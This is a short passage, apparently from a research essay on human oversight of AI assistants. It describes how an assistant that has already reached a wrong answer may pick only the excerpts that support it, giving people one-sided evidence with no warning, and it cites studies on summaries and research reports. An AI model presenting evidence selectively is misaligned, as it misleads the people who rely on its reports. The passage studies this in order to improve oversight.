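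The selection of excerpts can still be biased when the assistant leaves out its verdict. An assistant that has already reached a wrong answer may search for passages that support it, and the person then sees one-sided evidence without any warning. In Krishna and colleagues' study of summaries, highlighted source passages shown without a verdict didn't make people more accurate, although they could search the whole source themselves.

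An AI system's verdict also can't expose a mistake that the evaluator shares. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' 2026 study of research reports corrected none of the claims that they and the AI agent had both got wrong. A second agent assigned to find evidence for the opposite verdict might have given them a reason to recheck those claims.
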